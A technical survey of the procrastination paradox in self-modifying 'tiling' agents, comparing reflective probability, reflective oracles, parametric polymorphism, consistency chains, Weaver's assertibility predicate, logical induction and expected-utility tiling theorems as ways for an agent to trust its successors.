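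The reflection principle does not determine the probability that each agent presses, because when Pr(Later(n)) is exactly 1, the assignment may leave open whether Pr⌜Later(n)⌝ is 1 or slightly less. The fixed-point method can produce an assignment that gives probability 1 to the claim that some agent presses, but probability 0 to every Press(n).

We can remove most of this freedom by having the agents wait whenever the probability of a later press is at least 0.99, instead of requiring certainty. The same four steps show that Later(n) has probability at least 0.99 for every n. Whenever that probability is above 0.99, the reflection principle gives Press(n) probability 0.

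### Countable additivity

Probability theory normally rules out this combination. Consider the events "agent 0 is the first to press", "agent 1 is the first to press", and so on. If anyone presses, exactly one of these events happens. *Countable additivity* requires the probability that one of them happens to equal the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is 0, but the probability that someone presses is 1. The same conflict arises if we try to pick a natural number at random with all numbers equally likely, because each number must then have probability 0.

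*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) states the requirement for sentences under the name N-additivity. The probability of "some number has φ" must be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n)" as n grows. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved that a coherent assignment meets this condition exactly when it comes from a countably additive probability measure over models that contain only the ordinary numbers. Christiano's assignments also come from a countably additive measure, but one over all complete theories, including those with only nonstandard models. In the button case, a theory drawn at random from this measure almost always contains a nonstandard agent that presses the button.

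*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* credits Fallenstein with a result that reaches the same conclusion using only the liar sentence λ, without the button. The sentence "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1" has probability 1, and so does "Pr⌜λ⌝ > 1 − 1/n" for every n. There are only countably many of these sentences, so with probability 1 the random theory contains all of them. But no real number is below 1 and above 1 − 1/n for every n. Every coherent assignment that obeys the reflection principle therefore gives probability 0 to the theories in which Pr takes ordinary real values and the numbers are standard.

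The same post shows that countable additivity causes the failure. If we require only finite additivity, which concerns sums of finitely many probabilities, we can spread the same probabilities over standard theories alone. Then, for every n, the standard theories in which Pr⌜λ⌝ lies between 1 − 1/n and 1 have total probability 1, although no single theory has this property for every n. The construction also gives probability 1 to every true sentence of ordinary arithmetic. So the failure can be limited to sentences that contain the new vocabulary, as with FS. D_n, by contrast, proves a false arithmetical sentence.

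Campbell-Moore also applies McGee's theorem to probability, reading Tr⌜φ⌝ as "φ has probability 1". The generalisation principle follows from countable additivity. If every φ(n) has probability 1, then "one of the first n numbers lacks φ" has probability 0 for every n. In the limit, "some number lacks φ" also has probability 0, so "every number has φ" has probability 1. If an agent is also certain that its probabilities obey these laws, certain that it is certain, and so on, its theory is ω-inconsistent.

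This rules out a natural way of interpreting such probabilities. Suppose each possible world has a probability measure over worlds, and the probability of φ at a world is the measure of the set of worlds where φ holds. Campbell-Moore proves that no such interpretation exists if every measure is countably additive and every world has the standard natural numbers. In particular, none exists with finitely many worlds. The proof does not cover measures that are only finitely additive.

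The revision sequence for McGee's γ is an example. In one of Campbell-Moore's constructions, the probability of a sentence is the fraction of earlier stages at which it held. This fraction tends to 1 for γ, which is equivalent to "some level is not true", and for the sentence at each level, so all of these sentences have probability 1 at stage ω. The liar sentence for truth keeps alternating, so it has probability 1/2 at stage ω.

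Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, compare two axiom systems for an agent's degrees of belief. Both include the usual finite laws of probability and a rule that gives every theorem probability 1. The system with countable additivity is consistent, and its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent by McGee's argument. They call the ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and recommend the system without countable additivity, which has a standard model. Their verdict is much harsher than the one Horsten gave FS in 2005, when he and Halbach argued that ω-inconsistency did only limited harm. But countable additivity is easier to give up than the corresponding law of truth, because some probability theorists had long doubted that it applies to degrees of belief.

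### Trusting one's own probabilities

A successor is more useful if its parent can rely on its probabilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind in 1984: given that my later probability for φ will be a, my present probability for φ should be a. Cieśliński and colleagues show that the version for one's *present* probabilities is inconsistent even with their weaker system:

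1. Suppose "Pr⌜λ⌝ = 1" has positive probability. Given this sentence, the principle requires λ to have probability 1. But λ is equivalent to "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1", which has probability 0 given that Pr⌜λ⌝ = 1.
2. So "Pr⌜λ⌝ = 1" has probability 0. It is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ has probability 1.
3. The system has now proved "Pr⌜λ⌝ = 1", so its rule for theorems gives this sentence probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

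They add that this also counts against the original principle, because an agent that learns nothing new may have the same probabilities later. Campbell-Moore finds a consistent version for two agents by bringing back a truth predicate. One agent uses the other's probability for φ to set its own probability for "φ is true", not for φ itself.

A coherent assignment can obey Christiano's reflection principle without contradiction, but only if it gives probability 0 to the sentence "Pr is coherent and obeys the reflection principle". *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves this. The liar sentence λ shows why. The assignment gives probability 1 to "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1", but if Pr is coherent and obeys the principle, then Pr⌜λ⌝ = 1, by the argument given earlier. The assignment must therefore give probability 0 to the claim that Pr is coherent and obeys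 the principle. This result ended a plan to build an assignment that could strengthen its trust in itself by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle.

In the comments, a reader trying to break Fallenstein's procrastination proof suggested letting the assignment endorse a version of the principle with a margin of error, hoping that the agents could then no longer derive a probability arbitrarily close to 1 for an eventual press. Another commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof against a general principle of this kind for small margins, and a further reply suggested that it might cover only a slightly stronger principle. The four-step argument above does not need the assignment to endorse anything, so to block it, the margin would have to go into the principle that the assignment actually obeys.

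### Reflective oracles

Researchers later derived a simpler device, the reflective oracle, from Christiano's theory. It answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may toss coins and call the oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Random answers avoid a contradiction in the case of the liar, a program that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite. This program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

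The button story needs two programs for each step i:

- **A_i** is the agent, which outputs 1 if it presses. It asks the oracle about B_{i+1} with p = 1, and presses if the answer is no.
- **B_i** represents "pressed now or later". It outputs 1 if A_i or B_{i+1} does.

B_i uses the oracle to draw a bit with the same probabilities as B_{i+1}'s output, because if it ran B_{i+1} directly, the calls would never end.

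If B_{i+1} outputs 1 with probability below 1, the oracle must answer no, and agent i presses. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer, so the agent may press or wait.

Suppose B_i outputs 1 with probability below 1. B_i outputs 1 whenever B_{i+1} does, so B_{i+1} also outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then agent i must press, which makes B_i output 1 with certainty and contradicts the assumption. So every consistent oracle assigns probability 1 to "pressed now or later" at every step.

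But this leaves the agents free to do anything. Each B_i can output 1 just because B_{i+1} does, even if every A_i outputs 0. The consistent oracles therefore include one on which nobody ever presses and one on which everybody does.

This version involves no nonstandard numbers. If no agent presses, the rule for B_i requires only that B_i and B_{i+1} have the same output. They could all output 0, which would correctly describe what happens, or all output 1. The agents' own rule excludes all 0s, since an agent that expected no later press would press. In Christiano's theory, by contrast, "someone presses later" is an ordinary statement that some number has a property, and it can be wrong only because of nonstandard numbers.

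### Does an infinite delay matter?

The oracle version led to an online debate about whether the paradox is a real problem. One participant objected that nobody can pass a task along forever in a finite world, and that agents with infinite time run into trouble for many other reasons. He or she asked for a realistic, finite case in which this reasoning leads to a bad action. Those who replied did not give one, and agreed that the problem depends on endless delay.

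A small change to the oracle example supports the objection. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down before the next one runs, and B_i reflects this. A later press then has probability at most 0.999, so the oracle must answer no and agent 0 presses at once. This form of the paradox arises only if waiting looks exactly as good as pressing.

Another participant diagnosed the error as recursion without a base case. Each agent's confidence rests on the next agent's, and none rests on an actual button press. If the sequence of agents must end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent builds in a countdown, the last agent presses the button. This diagnosis is correct, and it matches Fallenstein's demand for a quantity that reaches zero after finitely many links. But a countdown brings back the limit on successors that the tiling researchers were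 trying to avoid.

The argument for taking the paradox seriously was that people see at once that they must press the button, even in the infinite case. A formal theory that misses something so obvious has not captured how people reason about such situations, so we have less reason to rely on it elsewhere. A reply cited the procrastination theorem, which establishes a conflict between endless trust and soundness. The first objector found this helpful, particularly the distinction between consistency and soundness, but still found it hard to care about infinite decision problems because so many methods of reasoning fail on them.

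The failure to press also differs from another problem with infinite time. Suppose pressing at step n is worth n/(n + 1), and never pressing is worth 0. Each delay improves the outcome, as long as the agent eventually presses. There is no best time to press, and an agent that always waits for something better gets nothing, even if it has no false beliefs about its successors. In the procrastination paradox, the agent can get the full value of 1 immediately, and it waits only because it is wrong about what later agents will do.

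In both problems, however, the value drops suddenly when the delay becomes infinite, because pressing very late is worth 1, or nearly 1, but never pressing is worth 0. Fallenstein suggested excluding such goals by requiring that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to the total value. One might then be able to prove that agents with reflective oracles choose well. Discounting is one way to meet this requirement. If each step of delay cuts the value of a press by 10%, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses at once.

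One participant who thought this would probably work was still unsure whether we should want goals of this kind. The participant asked whether a wonderful human civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Someone who answers no has a goal that Fallenstein's condition excludes, and discounting would replace that goal with a different one.

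## Agent designs that avoid the paradox and what each gives up

Discounting avoids the paradox by changing the agent's goal. Most other designs keep the goal and limit how far an agent trusts its successors.

### Set theory with little or no trust

If ZFC is sound, an agent that reasons in it is never wrong about its successors. It presses the button but cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

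Fallenstein and Soares find a similar problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is better than carrying on with its current proof checker. If the checker's theory were inconsistent, the checker could approve any plan, perhaps even the best one by luck. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

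Limited trust helps. The finite ladder from the tiling paper can start from ZFC instead of PA, which makes T_0 ZFC. An agent that uses T_7 can then approve a successor that uses T_6, and so on down to T_0. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if an inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a common assumption in set theory that goes beyond ZFC.

If the theories are also sound, the agents avoid the paradox. The agents that use T_7 to T_1 can each prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button, because each trusts the next. The agent that uses T_0 cannot prove this, so it presses. The goal needs no deadline because the ladder of theories supplies one, but the number of rewrites is fixed at seven from the start.

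### Parametric polymorphism

The 2013 tiling paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describes parametric polymorphism, a design by Fallenstein in which the countdown starts from an unspecified number κ. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any type of data. Here a proof has to work for any value of κ.

All the agents use one theory, PA_κ. It consists of PA with a new name κ and, for each formula φ, this axiom:

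If κ > 0, then: if PA_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So the theory trusts its own proofs only after lowering κ by one. It does not fix the value of κ, or even imply that κ is above zero.

We can show by induction that every theorem of PA_κ is true for every ordinary value of κ:

1. Let κ be 0. The new axioms apply only when κ > 0, so they hold trivially, and every theorem is true.
2. Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. The axiom for φ says that if PA_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) holds. This is true by our supposition, so all the axioms are true, and so are all the theorems.

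PA_κ therefore has standard models and is ω-consistent. The procrastination theorem does not apply to it, because PA_κ proves the trust schema only under the condition κ > 0. It cannot prove that condition, since it would then prove its own consistency. The first step of the induction also shows that any model of PA becomes a model of PA_κ if we let κ be 0, so PA_κ proves no more than PA about sentences that do not contain κ.

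The agents' goals also have to be stated in terms of κ. Suppose the agent at step t acts only on a proof in PA_κ that nothing goes wrong from step t to step t + κ, and it considers building a successor that uses the same theory and rule at step t + 1. If κ is 0, only the present step matters, and the agent can check that itself. If κ is above 0, the successor will act only on a proof that nothing goes wrong from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ. The axiom lets the agent trust what the successor proved with κ lowered by one, so the agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong up to step t + κ, as its rule requires. It therefore approves the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

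These agents cannot prove that their successors won't start to reason inconsistently after κ steps. This does not affect their decisions, because their goal does not extend that far. But what they prove is true for every value of κ, so this failure never actually happens.

The goal "the button is pressed by step 10" fits this pattern if we count an unpressed button at the end of step 10 as something going wrong. The agents at steps 0 to 9 can wait. The agent at step 10 has to cover the case κ = 0, in which only the present step counts, so it presses.

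The goal "the button is pressed eventually" does not fit this design, because it cannot fail at any particular step. We could replace it with "someone presses within κ steps", but κ might be 0, so the agent has to press now. If we leave κ out of the goal, the agent still has no reason to trust its successor when κ is 0, so it again presses now. The design therefore avoids the paradox, but the agent cannot delegate a task that has no deadline. Fallenstein also worked on a stronger version for goals that have no deadline at first but require some agent to choose one later.

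### The consistency chain W_n

Christiano and Fallenstein's chain from the December 2013 workshop uses a different theory for each agent. As before, ψ(n) means that n does not code a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1. W_n is PA plus a single axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(W_{n+1}).

PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so W_n proves that W_{n+1} is consistent. D_n had the same condition but asserted that the next theory was sound, not just consistent.

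Fallenstein proves that the chain is consistent if ZFC is. The proof is the same short argument that works for D_n, except that its finite chain now consists of PA, PA plus Con(PA), and so on.

W_n is also sound, because the only axiom it adds to PA is the consistency of W_{n+1}, which we have just shown to be true. This argument fails for D_n because its axioms are true only if the next theory is sound, and consistency does not guarantee soundness.

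An agent that uses W_n can rely on its successor's proofs of Π1 sentences, since any false Π1 sentence can be refuted in PA by a counterexample. "The button is pressed by step 10" is even simpler, because a finite computation settles it. Suppose agent 1 has proved in W_1 that its action leads to a press by step 10. If this were false, the computation would give a refutation in PA, so W_1 would be inconsistent. Agent 0 can prove that W_1 is consistent, so it can rely on agent 1 without knowing what agent 1 will do. Agents 0 to 9 can wait, but agent 10 presses because its theory is sound and so cannot prove that waiting leads to a press by step 10.

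"The button is pressed eventually" is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences, as PA plus ¬Con(PA) does. Agent 0 cannot prove that the button will be pressed just because W_1 proves it. It therefore cannot approve the delay based on agent 1's proof, so it presses the button itself. It could still delegate the task if it could prove directly that its successor would press the button, for example if the successor's program did nothing else.

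Each theory in the chain is weaker than the one before it, since W_n proves that W_{n+1} is consistent and W_{n+1} does not. Fallenstein points out that the loss is limited if strength is measured by the proof-theoretic ordinal, a common measure. This ordinal never rises along the chain, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep falling forever, so it is eventually constant. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

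The condition can also be that n does not code a contradiction in W_0 itself, rather than in ZFC. With this change, if W_0 were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories PA, PA plus Con(PA), and so on. Anyone who accepts that all of those theories are consistent can therefore accept the whole chain.

The sound chain that Łełyk and Walsh built over PA in 2025 goes further than W_n by extending trust to Σ1 sentences. Agents that use it can rely on a later agent to press the button, but some press it themselves because they run out of time before finding a proof that a later agent will.

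### The discounted decision rule

W_n can handle more goals if the agent values early results more than late ones. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares replaced their original decision rule with one that sums the expected utility at each future step. The utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor that shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. The agent may take an action if it proves that the action's total is at least as high as the fallback's.

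An infinite sum does not look like something one can check. But a finite part of the sum gives bounds on the rest, because no later step can be worth less than 0 or more than its full discounted weight. Let d_t be the discount factor at step t, u_t the utility at step t after the proposed action, and v_t the utility at step t after the fallback. The comparison is equivalent to this statement:

For all M and N, (d_0u_0 + … + d_Mu_M) + (d_{M+1} + d_{M+2} + …) ≥ d_0v_0 + … + d_Nv_N.

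The left side is the action's value up to step M, with every later step counted as perfect, and the right side is the fallback's value up to step N, with every later step counted as worthless. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, this inequality holds for every M and N. Conversely, if it holds for every M and N, letting both grow without limit shows that the action's total value is at least the fallback's.

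If the utilities, the discount factors and their infinite total are computable rational numbers, a computer can check the inequality for any particular M and N. The whole statement is therefore Π1, and W_n can trust W_{n+1} about it.

For example, suppose pressing the button turns on a lamp, each step with the lamp on is worth 1, and d_t is 0.9^t. The discount factors add up to 10, so pressing now is worth 10. Waiting one step is worth at most 9, even if the lamp is on at every later step. The inequality fails when M is 0 and N is 21, because the left side is 9 and the right side is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^21, which is about 9.02. PA proves this, so no consistent theory that contains PA proves that waiting is as good as pressing. An agent that used D_n would still press, even though D_n proves a false statement about ZFC.

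The rule still allows delegation when waiting has a benefit. Suppose the agent's fallback is to turn on a dim lamp worth 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. It could instead use this step to build a successor whose fallback is to turn on a brighter lamp at the next step, worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The successor will depart from its fallback only if it proves that the alternative is at least as good. The agent trusts such a proof, so it can conclude that building the successor is worth at least 5.4, whatever the successor does.

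This conclusion also limits how long later agents can delay, so the discount creates a deadline that nobody had to choose. If no lamp were on for the first six steps, the total could not exceed 10 × 0.9^6, or about 5.3. Because the theories are sound, the total is at least 5.4, so some lamp must be on during those steps.

Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the last part of their proof, in which this rule replaces the original one. The main drawback is that the agent cares about timing even if its designers don't. With a discount of 0.9, a lamp that comes on 50 steps from now is worth about half a per cent of one that comes on now. A discount closer to 1 reduces this effect, but then the agent may have to look further ahead to see that a delay is too long.

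### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver proposed in 2013 that when an agent learns that A has a proof, it should infer only that A is assertible, written □A, and not A itself. Weaver's axioms allow the step from A to □A but not from □A to A.

The system S_□ starts with a theory S, such as PA, and adds these axioms and Weaver's jump axiom, which says that all the other axioms are assertible. S_□ can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, because the jump axiom is itself assertible (since A implies □A) and each step of a proof preserves assertibility. This gives a weaker form of the trust schema, in which "S_□ proves A" implies □A instead of A.

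S_□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By Weaver's argument against reflective coherence, S_□ can prove, for every x, that it proves "x does not code a contradiction". Each of these sentences is then assertible, and by the generalisation principle so is the claim that there is no contradiction. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because S_□ cannot infer A from □A.

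Weaver adds the *box rule*, under which □A permits any action that A permits. A machine can then act when its assistant reports a proof of A, without checking the proof line by line. It can also act on "A, or A is provable", since both halves imply □A.

If S is sound, an agent using S_□ can safely act on a proof of □A for an arithmetical sentence A, even though □A does not imply A. Weaver proves that, under this condition, S_□ does not prove A, □A, □□A or any longer version when A is false. So if the button agents all use S_□, and one of them waits because it has proved □□ "a later agent presses", then a later agent does press.

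The usual argument for waiting does not produce such a proof. If the next agent waits, it has proved the statement that a later agent presses, preceded by some number of □s. The present agent can add one more □, but it does not know how many there are, so it has no definite sentence to act on. Fallenstein described this problem with unannounced levels, and here it prevents the agents from procrastinating.

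The box rule allows a machine to rely on an assistant that only proves theorems. Allowing a successor to act is harder, because the agent has to approve every decision the successor might make. Weaver therefore gives the agents different standards. An agent that needs a proof that its action makes the goal assertible three times over (□□□) can approve a successor that needs only □□. That successor can approve one that needs a single □, which can approve one that needs a proof of the goal itself. In the button example, the fourth agent has to press the button. Weaver's theorem shows that the earlier delays are safe, and the goal needs no deadline. All four agents use the same theory, so the successors lose no mathematical ability, but the chain is as limited as the one from T_7 to T_0.

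To make the chain endless, Weaver sets the numbers of □s with the κ's described earlier, which decrease by one forever. He assumes that his two theorems still hold for the enlarged theory. But the theorem about false sentences cannot hold:

1. As we saw, the theory proves for each n that κ_1 is not n. PA can verify this for all n at once.
2. Every theorem is assertible, so for every n, "κ_1 is not n" is assertible.
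3. By the generalisation principle, "κ_1 is not equal to any number" is assertible.
4. κ_1 is itself a number in this theory, so "κ_1 is not κ_1" is assertible, and so is 0 = 1.

Everything follows from 0 = 1, so the theory proves that every sentence is assertible. Every action then meets every agent's standard, whatever the goal. The theory remains consistent, because □ can apply to every sentence. We could block line 2 by leaving the axioms about the κ's out of the jump axiom, but the agents could then no longer prove that all theorems are assertible, which they need to do to approve one another.

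Weaver noticed the same effect in a different case. If S is PA plus ¬Con(PA), then S_□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The endless chain produces the effect without this false axiom, because ω-inconsistency is enough.

Weaver returned to the subject in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), which keeps the T-schema for meaningful sentences and proves its system consistent. The system does not settle whether the liar sentence is meaningful. It proves that the sentence cannot be meaningless, but also that if it is meaningful, 0 = 1 is assertible. So assuming that 0 = 1 is not assertible leads to a contradiction. Weaver accepts this because, in a logic without the law of excluded middle, it means only that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

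Unlike the 2013 system, the new system has a rule that lets one infer A once □A has been proved. But it has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "some later agent presses" for an infinite sequence of agents, and therefore does not address delegation.

### Logical induction

Abram Demski, who has continued the work on tiling, has given up on designs based on proof. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, a late-2024 call for help with this research, he wrote that results about probabilities seem strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to requiring a proof for every action.

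One basis for this work is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them day by day, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that the usual test of whether a person's probabilities are rational is that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets on which that person is certain to lose money. A reasoner with limited time always fails this test if the bookmaker knows every logical consequence of the reasoner's beliefs. Logical induction therefore requires only that such bets are not easy to find.

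"Logical Induction" includes a theorem about self-trust. Roughly, the probability that the method assigns to a sentence on day n, given that its probability will be above p on some later day, is at least about p, and the error disappears as n grows. The later probabilities can come from the same method, so there is no need for a chain of weaker and weaker theories. To avoid the liar paradox, the theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually near p.

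The self-trust theorem does not rule out endless delay. Suppose no version of the agent ever presses, and PA proves this for each version separately but cannot prove the general statement. The probability that a logical inductor based on PA assigns to a sentence tends to zero only if PA refutes the sentence. So the probability of "some version presses" stays above some positive number, although the sentence is false. If an agent waits whenever this probability is at least 0.99, the theorem does not prevent the probability from settling at 0.995, and the agent would then wait forever. Its present probability would agree with its later ones, as the theorem requires, and no observation would ever show that they were all too high.

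### Tiling with expected utility

*Understanding Trust* proves tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. The results concern whether it would ever strictly prefer to modify itself.

The first result is for an agent that chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The only assumption is that the value of a policy depends on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already worked out all its later choices does not have to trust anyone. Their main theorem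 is for an agent that chooses each action separately, and it has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification**: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fairness**: fixing a response is worth the same as acting normally when the agent would have given that response anyway.
- **Faith in its own choices**: if the agent knows only that its other response will be the best one, it expects at least as much utility as from the best pair of responses it could name.
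- **Coordination**: the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of its decision rule**: the agent is certain that it follows this rule, although it may not know what it will choose.

The proof shows that a self-modifying action is not strictly better than the best ordinary one. Fairness implies that the modification is worth the same as an ordinary action together with a known response elsewhere, which is worth no more than the best pair of responses. The agent's faith in its choices implies that the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and leaving the other response to be whichever is best. The last two assumptions imply that this will happen without any modification.

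The agent does not have to predict its other responses, so the result respects the Vingean principle. Demski and colleagues concede that the third assumption comes close to violating it. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, and they suggest that Christiano's theory of self-describing probabilities could make this part rigorous.

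The theorem does not involve time, and its conclusion does not guarantee that the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can press at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, a press at any step is worth 1, and the agent gives each later step an independent 50% chance of a press. It is then certain that some later version will press, so pressing and waiting are both worth 1. If it always settles ties by waiting, it never presses. A modification that forces a press at step 5 is also worth 1, so the agent does not strictly prefer it, which is consistent with the theorem. The five assumptions do not seem to exclude this case, because the agent can know its decision rule without knowing how the rule will settle the ties. Any discount on later presses would break the tie in favour of pressing.

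Demski and colleagues expect that more realistic theorems will also have to limit self-modification in some way. They point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether starting an infinite chain of modifications is good, because at any finite time it has not yet observed all the consequences.

In February 2026 Demski wrote in *coherent care* that he had many ideas for the next tiling theorem but was struggling to narrow them down to an achievable step. According to his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS (*Abram Demski*), he has since turned to a model closer to what happens at AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

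*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026), a follow-up to the 2025 theorem, weakens the assumption about the agent's faith in its own choices. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best pair's value by at most ε, the advantage of modifying itself is also at most ε, because the other steps of the proof do not enlarge the error. The paper also gives conditions under which the average error of an agent that learns over many rounds tends to zero. Such an agent can still make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough, for example in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

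One version of the result also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in another. Without this assumption, the agent can pick the worse action. In the paper's example, one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other choice, and a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if taking the first action is a sign that the other choice will be the bad one, and taking the second is a sign that it will be the good one, the agent compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the second. To avoid needing the assumption, the paper proposes that the agent either accept a weaker kind of optimality or commit to exploring its environment.

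The follow-up requires finitely many observations and actions, and rewards that the agent can track from round to round. An endless series of button decisions does not meet these conditions if each step counts as a new observation. The agent also cannot track its reward if the only goal is that someone eventually presses the button, because it can never tell in any round that it has failed.
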